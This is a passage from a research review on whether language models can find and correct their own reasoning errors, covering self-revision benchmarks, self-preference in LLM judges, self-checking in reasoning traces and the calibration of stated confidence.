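Huang and colleagues tested unaided revision on models that are now several generations old. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 received the full test sets of 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA. The other models received 200 questions from each set. For the results in the last column, the researchers used the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

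| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | Not tested |
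| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |
| Llama-2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |

Every model had lower accuracy after revision. GPT-4-Turbo's final losses were only two or three questions out of 200, which could be chance, but Llama-2's losses were far too large to be chance. Other wordings of the feedback request did not raise accuracy either.

The last column shows why earlier studies reported success. Two methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Under this rule, a model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, and it gets another guess after each wrong answer. Stechly and colleagues point out that on a multiple-choice question, a program could succeed just by never repeating a rejected option.

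Without the labels, revision has to repair more answers than it spoils. If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and l the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy rises only if:

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,l$$

GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so revision could raise its accuracy only if the fraction of wrong answers it corrected was more than 21 times the fraction of right answers it made wrong. A strong solver can therefore lose accuracy through revision even if it is much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

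Some of the earlier gains also came from weak initial prompts. Huang and colleagues repeated a test in which the model had to write text using given concepts, and a method called Self-Refine raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the initial score was 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested error finding separately from error repair. It introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn, with the first error marked in each. The five tasks included sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them and closing brackets in the right order. In one solution, the model sorted four words alphabetically but dropped "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. People without specialist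 knowledge agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were.

Tyen and colleagues asked five models to name the first faulty step in a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 52.9% when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2 Unicorn, the only model grading its own work, reached 23.7% with yes/no answers and 24.7% when it reasoned first. The researchers warn that PaLM 2's result may be biased because they chose the solutions by whether its final answers were right, and about 85% were wrong in most tasks. Judging each step separately led the models to report more errors in solutions that had none.

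In a test of whether PaLM 2 could correct a reasoning error, the model was told which step was wrong. It rewrote that step at temperature 1, up to eight times, until the result differed from the original, and then completed the solution. A comparison test repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
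|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Telling PaLM 2 where the error was helped on every task, but giving it a random location produced about 30% to 60% of the same gain, so part of the improvement came from simply trying again. The experiment shows that PaLM 2 could repair more errors than it could find, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Theron's later experiment with inserted warnings found a similar difference between finding and repairing errors in much smaller models.

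The benefit also depends on how often the model's first answer is right. The procedure revises solutions that have a faulty step but a right answer, and some of those answers become wrong. On the object-tracking task, the figures in the table imply that repair would lower accuracy if the model already solved more than about 87% of the problems, even with perfect knowledge of the errors. The estimate is rough because only 45 of the solutions tested on that task had right answers.

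Tyen and colleagues also simulated imperfect error finders. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers made wrong once the finder's accuracy reached about 60% to 70%. None of the five models reached that accuracy on average.

### Planning problems with exact checkers

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it in a separate prompt and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, the program checked the solution instead and reported only whether it was right. The researchers also tried giving no feedback and repeating the original prompt, up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

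| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, with feedback | Exact checker, prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking reduced the number of solved problems in three of the four sets. In a test of its checking on graph colouring, where no two connected points may have the same colour, GPT-4 accepted only 5 of 118 correct solutions, along with 25 of 382 wrong ones. It kept rejecting correct answers until the rounds ran out.

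On the Game of 24, GPT-4 was a fairly good checker, accepting 79% of correct expressions and 10% of wrong ones. But if only 5% of its proposals are correct, these rates imply that only about 29% of the proposals it accepts are correct. It also rejected some expressions after correctly calculating that they equalled 24.

Blocksworld planning is an exception to the negative results. GPT-4 solved 15 more problems when it checked its own plans than when it made a single attempt, while a majority vote among 15 samples solved only two more than a single attempt. As a checker, GPT-4 accepted about 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones, and the plans it proposed were often right. Unaided checking can therefore work when the checker is reasonably accurate and good candidates are common.

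The exact checkers did better everywhere, mostly because GPT-4 could make many guesses and the checkers never accepted a wrong one. Their feedback mattered less, since repeating the same prompt worked about as well overall as telling GPT-4 that its last answer was wrong.

### What counts as a fair test

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks by prompting alone. Several studies that seemed to show success had used correct answers during revision or poor prompts for the first response. In a fair test, the first response must be the best the model can produce with the same information it has during revision.

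If a system searches the web only when revising an answer, any improvement may come from the search rather than the revision. Searching before the first answer might have worked just as well. Running code is different, because the code has to exist before running it can reveal a mistake.

Kamoi and colleagues identify some tasks that suit self-correction without outside help. When listing politicians born in New York, for example, a model can check each name separately, which is easier than checking the whole list at once. They conclude that models can usually improve an answer given reliable feedback, and that the main difficulty is producing that feedback.

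They also expect self-correction to work on the Game of 24, because it is easy to check whether an expression equals 24. Stechly and colleagues' results for GPT-4 do not support this. Yao and colleagues' tree search did much better on such games, but it compared many partial solutions, so its success does not show that GPT-4 could correct a single answer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models such as QwQ-32B have weakened the claim that language models can't find reasoning errors. However, QwQ-32B's strong results on *ProcessBench* came from grading other models' solutions, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can find mistakes it would also make itself.

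Training a model to solve problems better doesn't necessarily improve its ability to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve maths problems, then measured how accurately they judged solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% for the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest. The smallest model's judgements of its own answers did not improve during training either. The largest model's gain suggests that whether checking improves with solving may depend on model size.

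A verifier can also correctly label a solution incorrect without finding the error. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a solution that gave 54 for a counting problem whose answer is 48. A verifier without special training labelled the solution incorrect, but ended its explanation by stating that the final answer was correct. A test that counts only verdicts would score this as a success, although the explanation would not help a model repair the solution.

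The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares published results in arithmetic, commonsense reasoning, planning and programming. Models that tried to correct themselves without help had mixed results and often did worse, while external checks or stronger feedback improved on the starting result in every comparison. The studies used different models and prompts, and some external checks used correct answers to decide when to stop, so the comparison doesn't measure how much an ordinary user would gain.

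Current systems that work through a command line often also have to decide whether to check their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) separates three questions: whether the system starts a check, whether the check gives the right verdict, and whether the system repairs an error it detects. If a system checks 80% of its wrong solutions, detects the error in half of those and repairs 60% of the errors it detects, it corrects only 24% of its wrong solutions. These systems can also run programs and tests, so a successful check may depend on external evidence rather than the model's own judgement.

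## How models judge their own steps compared with other authors' steps

When a model accepts its own faulty step but rejects a similar one by another author, it looks biased towards itself. At least three different things can produce this pattern:

- Conversational role: the model is more lenient towards a step in its own turn than towards the same step in a user's message.
- Likelihood: the model gives higher grades to text it finds probable, whoever wrote it, and its own text usually is.
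- Shared ignorance: the model lacks the knowledge it would need to catch the mistake, which is also why it made the mistake.

The difference matters in practice. Pasting a solution into a new conversation removes the effect of conversational role, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge.

### An experiment to separate the causes

In the faulty program for Grace and Alex, for example, the fourth line wrongly adds the 2. An experimenter could test for each cause by changing one thing at a time.

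| Possible cause | What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational role | Whether the line appears in the model's turn or the user's message | The text and the question about it | The line gets a higher grade in the model's turn |
| Likelihood | The wording, to make the line more or less probable | The content, the problem and the role | The more probable wording gets a higher grade |
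| Shared ignorance | Whether the model can usually solve the problem | The role and the probability of the text | The model accepts more errors on problems it can't solve |

The experiment also needs correct lines. If moving a line into the model's turn raises the grades of correct and wrong lines equally, the model has become more lenient but no worse at telling them apart.

### The same error in two places

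To test the effect of conversational role, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In one example, which asks for 1 + 1, the model left "The answer is 3" uncorrected in its own reply but corrected it in the user's message.

The test cases were 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 solutions from PRM800K with mistakes that a model had really made. Tsui counted how often each model still reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as:

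$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

On the GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 1.9% of cases when the error was in its own turn and in 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. This gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%, where zero would mean that the error's position made no difference.

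The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that ran without extended reasoning, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the 14 models' average share of correct answers in each condition, including a third in which Tsui added "Wait" after an error in the model's turn.

| Test cases | Error in the model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
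|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K solutions | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models' lack of knowledge can't explain these gaps, because they could still reach the right answer when many of the same errors appeared in a user's message. However, the two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. A model has to respond to a user's message and can solve the problem again to do so, while in its own turn it can just finish the reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role.

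"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every case in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct solution. Theron's low ratings also prompted models to reconsider, and models lost right answers when those ratings followed correct steps.

#### Why the position matters

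Tsui attributes the blind spot to assistants' training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In five such datasets, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. These counts are a rough measure, since longer texts have more room for such words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples with corrections reduced the blind spot, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

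Tsui also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If h is a model's activations at the last token of an error, the average difference between the two positions over N test cases is:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model's turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's message}}\right)$$

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. With the error still in the model's own turn, subtracting three times d from one layer's activations raised Llama's share of right answers on the GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%. An equally large change in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Qwen's share rose from 19.0% to 31.4% when d was subtracted, and to 19.1% with the random change. The direction calculated from GSM8K solutions also worked on the PRM800K solutions.

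These experiments show that the models' internal representation of role affects whether they correct an error, but at this strength it accounts for only part of the gap. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along the same direction, so it appears to work differently.

### Errors the models really made

The models caught far fewer of their own natural errors than planted errors. Tsui gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions, each placed in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. The table compares planted errors with the models' own errors from *ProcessBench*, all placed in the user's message.

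| Model | Planted errors, GSM8K | Own errors, all *ProcessBench* problems | Own errors, GSM8K and MATH problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

Most of the difference probably comes from how the two kinds of error are selected. Suppose a model can solve 90 of 100 problems. If an experimenter plants an error in a solution to each problem, 90 of those errors are in problems the model can solve. The model's own errors all come from the other ten, where it may not know enough to notice them. A planted error is also another author's mistake, which the model may have no tendency to make.

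The blind-spot formula is not useful for natural errors because Tsui selected errors that the model had left uncorrected in its own turn, which makes the success rate in that turn zero by definition. Tsui therefore treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch but didn't. Even this bound is uncertain because it relies on counting right answers. A model may reach the right answer by solving the problem again without noticing the error, or it may notice the error but fail to repair it.

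The 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many of its own mistakes a model could catch if someone moved them to a user's message. For small models, roughly nine in ten natural errors would remain uncorrected after the move.

### When someone asks for a grade

Tsui measured whether models corrected an error in their own turn without being asked to check. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models for a grade, which is closer to step confidence. GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each one was to be correct. Automatic tests showed which fixes worked.

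GPT-5's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when its code appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated code from its previous turn in response to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Ratings rose more for failed fixes than for working ones, so general leniency does not fully explain the change.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 code, the AUROC was 0.99 whether the code appeared in a user's message or in Claude's own turn. In this test, the AUROC fell only when the rater had written the text itself and the text appeared in its own turn. Tsui, by contrast, found that whose turn the text appeared in had a large effect even when the errors came from other authors. One possible reason is that a request for a rating already prompts a model to check, and Tsui's models received no such request.

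The grades a model gives its steps while solving a problem resemble the ratings GPT-5 gave in the same reply as the work it rated. The model's role in the conversation may therefore contribute to the high confidence that Theron measured where models made errors, although Khullar and colleagues tested ratings of whole pieces of code rather than reasoning steps. In their multiple-choice tests, models also rated an option higher after choosing it.

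### Preference for a model's own text

Older research studies judges that compare or score whole texts. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or people, and self-recognition as its ability to tell those outputs apart from other texts. The study found that models with better self-recognition tended to show stronger self-preference, although a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

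Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges favoured texts with low perplexity, whether or not they had written them. A text has low perplexity when the model assigns it high probability. The paper proposed a simpler explanation for self-preference, that a judge favours its own text only because that text tends to have low perplexity.

Later tests have given this explanation mixed support. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in writing style by having judges score selections that they or other models had made. The judges' apparent preference for their own selections was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness. However, labels attributing identical material to the judge or to another author changed its scores,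 which perplexity can't explain. Khullar and colleagues found that telling models who wrote risky code had little effect on their ratings of it, so the influence of such labels seems to depend on the task.

Quality is a problem for all such comparisons, because a strong model may prefer its own answers for the good reason that they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They looked only at failed criteria and calculated:

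$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the judge's own failures that it passes}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient towards its own work and other models' work. On a programming benchmark, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so its ratio is probably high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. On a benchmark of simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

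Pombal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to spot. They divided the programs into four groups by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and zero in the easiest. General difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but GPT-5 may still miss its own mistakes because it lacks the same knowledge when judging as when writing. A mistake that most judges catch easily can be hard for GPT-5, and such mistakes are most likely to occur in GPT-5's own failures. Perplexity explained less of the self-preference than self-recognition and output length did.

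### Checking relatives and strangers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, checking helped most when models judged solutions from other model families, and little when they judged their own or those from their own family. The prompt presented every solution as a student's answer, so conversational role can't explain the differences. The main comparison used 21 Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

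Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

The study measures how much accuracy rises after discarding the solutions a model rejects, as Song and colleagues' gap does. This measure puts strong models at a disadvantage when they check themselves, because a model that solves 85% of problems can gain at most 15 points. The same model checking a solver with 45% accuracy could add up to 55. The rate at which a model accepts wrong solutions has no such limit, so it is better evidence of a real difference between how models judge their own work and how they judge others'.

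Strong models may also gain little from judging their own steps because they already checked them while writing the solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that missed an error in its first check is likely to miss it again.

Across 108 pairs of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the checker and the solver tended to write similar solutions. This suggests that a checker's similarity to the solver matters even when the checker didn't write the solution. The correlation could arise because checkers favor text to which they assign high likelihood, or because they have the same gaps in knowledge as the solver, since models that write alike probably also have similar knowledge and misconceptions.

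#### QwQ-32B on its own reasoning and a peer's

In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between how QwQ-32B judged its own flawed reasoning and how it judged DeepSeek-R1's. The reasoning was about logic puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams.

| QwQ-32B's verdict | Own flawed reasoning (768 cases) | DeepSeek-R1's flawed reasoning (648 cases) |
|---|---|---|
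| Flagged as flawed | 17.3% | 44.1% |
| Accepted as sound | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| No verdict within the token limit | 14.9% | 10.6% |

Halder and colleagues attribute the gap to a "self-confirmation bias", but the two columns cover different errors. QwQ's own errors all come from puzzles it failed, while DeepSeek-R1's include puzzles that QwQ may be able to solve. Suppose QwQ flags 70% of errors on puzzles it can solve and 15% on puzzles it can't, whoever wrote the reasoning. It would then flag 15% of its own errors. If it could solve half of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 failed, it would flag 42.5% of DeepSeek-R1's errors. These rates are invented, but they produce nearly the same gap as the experiment without assuming that QwQ favors its own work.

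A second check rarely led QwQ to reject flawed reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that it had wrongly accepted. It changed its verdict in only 12 of 273 cases and reached no verdict in 140. Another model wrote this reasoning, so a preference for its own text isn't needed to explain why QwQ kept its verdicts either. A fairer comparison of the two authors would use only puzzles that both models had failed, and would include sound reasoning to measure false alarms.

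## Self-checking inside long reasoning traces

Reasoning models often comment on their own work unprompted. In the middle of a trace, a model may write "wait", "let me check" or "alternatively" and then go over a step again. Some models learn to do this during reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and others by imitating the traces of a larger model.

In the problem about Grace and Alex, a trace might run: "Alex weighs 2 + 4 × 125 = 502 pounds. Wait, it's 2 pounds less, so 498." If the model were instead asked to grade the first step and gave it 5%, the grade would mark the step as doubtful without correcting the 502. A remark like "Wait" gives no probability and may not name a step, but it can lead directly to a correction. Silence is harder to interpret, because a model that writes nothing after a step may be confident in it or may not have checked it.

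A model's self-checking remarks carry information about its steps if they follow wrong steps more often than correct ones. A remark can also help without carrying information, since models corrected more of their errors when Tsui inserted "Wait" after the errors.

### Whether reflections change the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after they reach an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, on five sets of maths problems. gpt-oss-120b marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. A reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next.

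More than 90% of reflections repeated the earlier answer or gave another correct form of it. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how well the models check their answers, because many first answers were right and a good checker should confirm those. The share of wrong first answers that a model corrects is more informative. A second experiment, in which Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, allows a rough estimate of this share for that model. The last column below shows the estimate, calculated by dividing the gain from continuing past the first answer by the share of first answers that were wrong.

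| Problems | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Accuracy, full trace | Wrong first answers repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

Qwen3-8B repaired about half of its wrong first answers on the easiest set and roughly one in six on the hardest. These estimates are probably somewhat high because the detector sometimes stops the model at a line that isn't an answer. The MATH500 figure also rests on a net gain of only 15 problems. The pattern still fits the earlier finding that models miss most errors on problems they can't solve.

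The analysis also leaves out every check made before the first answer. If a model corrects 502 to 498 before adding Grace's weight, the correction isn't counted as a reflection. In two models compared before and after reinforcement learning, first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while reflections contributed only 0.3 and 0.1 points of the improvement. Better checking of individual steps could explain part of the rise in first-answer accuracy, but the study can't separate it from better solving.

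### Whether the wording matches internal confidence

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (June 2026) compares how certain a model sounds at each reasoning step with how certain its internal signals suggest it is. The researchers split each trace into steps at blank lines, and Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each step's decisiveness from 0 (very hesitant) to 1 (fully assertive). Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.88 for short hedged statements and 0.63 for longer texts.

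The study estimates internal confidence, C, in three ways:

- DeepConf uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. It averages their negative logarithms, and the study divides the average by eight and caps it at 1. Five equally likely tokens give 0.20, while one token at 99% and four at 0.25% give 0.60.
- RCC (Recurrent Confidence Chain) starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, filtered by how closely they relate to the previous step. It then gives this value a weight of 0.4 and the running confidence from earlier steps a weight of 0.6. A step at 0.40 after a running value of 0.90 gets 0.70.
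- Sampling consistency has the model continue ten times from the same prefix. C is the share of continuations that a small Qwen model judges consistent with the original step. To save computation, the study samples at most 20 steps per trace.

The faithfulness of a step is:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

A step that expresses 0.90 confidence when C is 0.60 has a faithfulness, F, of 0.70. To score a whole dataset, the researchers average F over each trace and sort the traces by C into groups of equal size. They weight each group by the width of its confidence range so that the most common confidence level doesn't dominate the score.

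The study covers seven models and five datasets: olympiad-style maths (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (HLE), law (LegalBench) and story puzzles (MuSR). The table gives averages over all five datasets for the two models in the main comparison.

| | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| Decisiveness | 0.72 | 0.63 |
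| Internal confidence: DeepConf, RCC, sampling | 0.77, 0.73, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.81, 0.76 |
| Faithfulness: DeepConf, RCC, sampling | 0.78, 0.77, 0.66 | 0.76, 0.73, 0.67 |

The wording reflected difficulty only weakly. From AIME to HLE, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 6.3%, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 11.2% and its decisiveness from 0.75 to 0.55.

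The choice of estimator changed the results considerably. Across individual steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf but only 0.16 with sampling consistency. The three methods seem to measure different things, so a low score doesn't show that a model is understating its uncertainty.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On SuperGPQA, Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 while its DeepConf confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79, and its faithfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.60. Qwen's faithfulness dropped from 0.85 to 0.68. The models had learned to sound hesitant without a matching drop in internal confidence. Because they learned by imitation, these results don't show that reinforcement learning has the same effect.

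Prompts that asked for honest hedging raised accuracy but left average faithfulness almost unchanged.

#### Faithful wording and correct steps

A faithful step can still be wrong, because the formula for faithfulness (F) doesn't use the correct answer. If a model writes "Alex clearly weighs 502 pounds", which sounds 0.90 certain (D), and nine of ten new samples repeat the misreading (C = 0.90), F is the maximum of 1 even though the step is false. If the model instead writes "Alex probably weighs 498 pounds", with D at 0.70 and all ten samples in agreement, F is only 0.70 even though the step is correct.

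Calibration compares how certain many such steps sound with how often they are right, regardless of C. If 70% of the steps that sound 0.70 certain are right, the wording is calibrated, even when C is 1.00 for all of them. Had those steps sounded 0.90 certain, the wording would be 20 points too confident, even if it matched C exactly.

One story puzzle in the study shows how far an internal estimate can be from the truth. The question was where a character would look for a logbook that someone else had moved. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and chose the wrong place, with a sampling confidence of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B wrote 147 steps and answered correctly, but had a sampling confidence of 0.54.

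A high average faithfulness score can also come from uniform certainty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 on AIME with DeepConf, one of the highest scores in the study, because its decisiveness and internal confidence were both close to 1.

### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence in their final answers than ordinary models do. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with versions not trained to reason at length. Each model solved a question, assessed its own confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. The table shows three pairs on two sets of factual questions, with the ordinary model first.

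| Models | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.9 → 4.2 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 29.7 → 19.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 8.4 → 2.9 | 0.68 → 0.78 | 24.6 → 20.9 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 13.0 → 10.4 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 30.2 → 28.8 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

Greater accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, because all three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA. But only the GLM reasoning model was much better than its counterpart at separating right answers from wrong ones, and all three reasoning models were still about 20 to 29 points off on the harder set.

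Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by having GPT-4.1 edit traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They then showed R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the edited versions and collected its confidence again.

| Reasoning shown to the model | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 4.2 | 0.78 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 10.9 | 0.84 |
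| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 0.73 |
| No reasoning | 15.0 | 0.69 |

Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It reported almost only 95% or 65% confidence, and used 65% mostly for wrong answers. The hedges therefore lowered its confidence but weren't needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Removing the alternatives worsened both its calibration and its ability to separate the two. The test partly builds in this result, because the edited trace kept only the text that supported the final answer, and one-sided evidence should raise any reader's confidence.

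Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points. Forcing reasoning models to reason for longer did not reliably improve their calibration further.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied the length of the reasoning directly. They gave 270 questions to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with a fixed token budget, and added "Wait" whenever the model stopped early. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.80, and longer traces to as much as 0.88. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On factual questions, AUROC improved even though accuracy did not.

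For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy. This method samples ten answers without reasoning, groups those with the same meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. If p_g is the share of answers in group g, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers are identical and 0.61 when they split seven to three. When each method used about 220 tokens per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. On factual questions, the scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.84.

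Podolak and Verma conclude that the model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives in its trace, and that the model has no hidden sense of certainty to report. A separate model that read only the trace gave very similar confidence values. Their conclusion goes somewhat beyond this evidence. On factual questions, stated confidence already had an AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning, and a model trained to reason first may simply be bad at reporting confidence when it can't reason first. If they are right, though, a percentage written straight after a step, before the model has considered any alternative, should carry little information. That would fit Theron's results for models not trained to reason first.

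### Reading correctness from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, also called hidden states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was right. They cut traces from six reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged the pieces so that each contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each answer by comparing it with the correct one. In its simplest form, the probe calculates:

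$$p = \sigma(w \cdot e + b)$$

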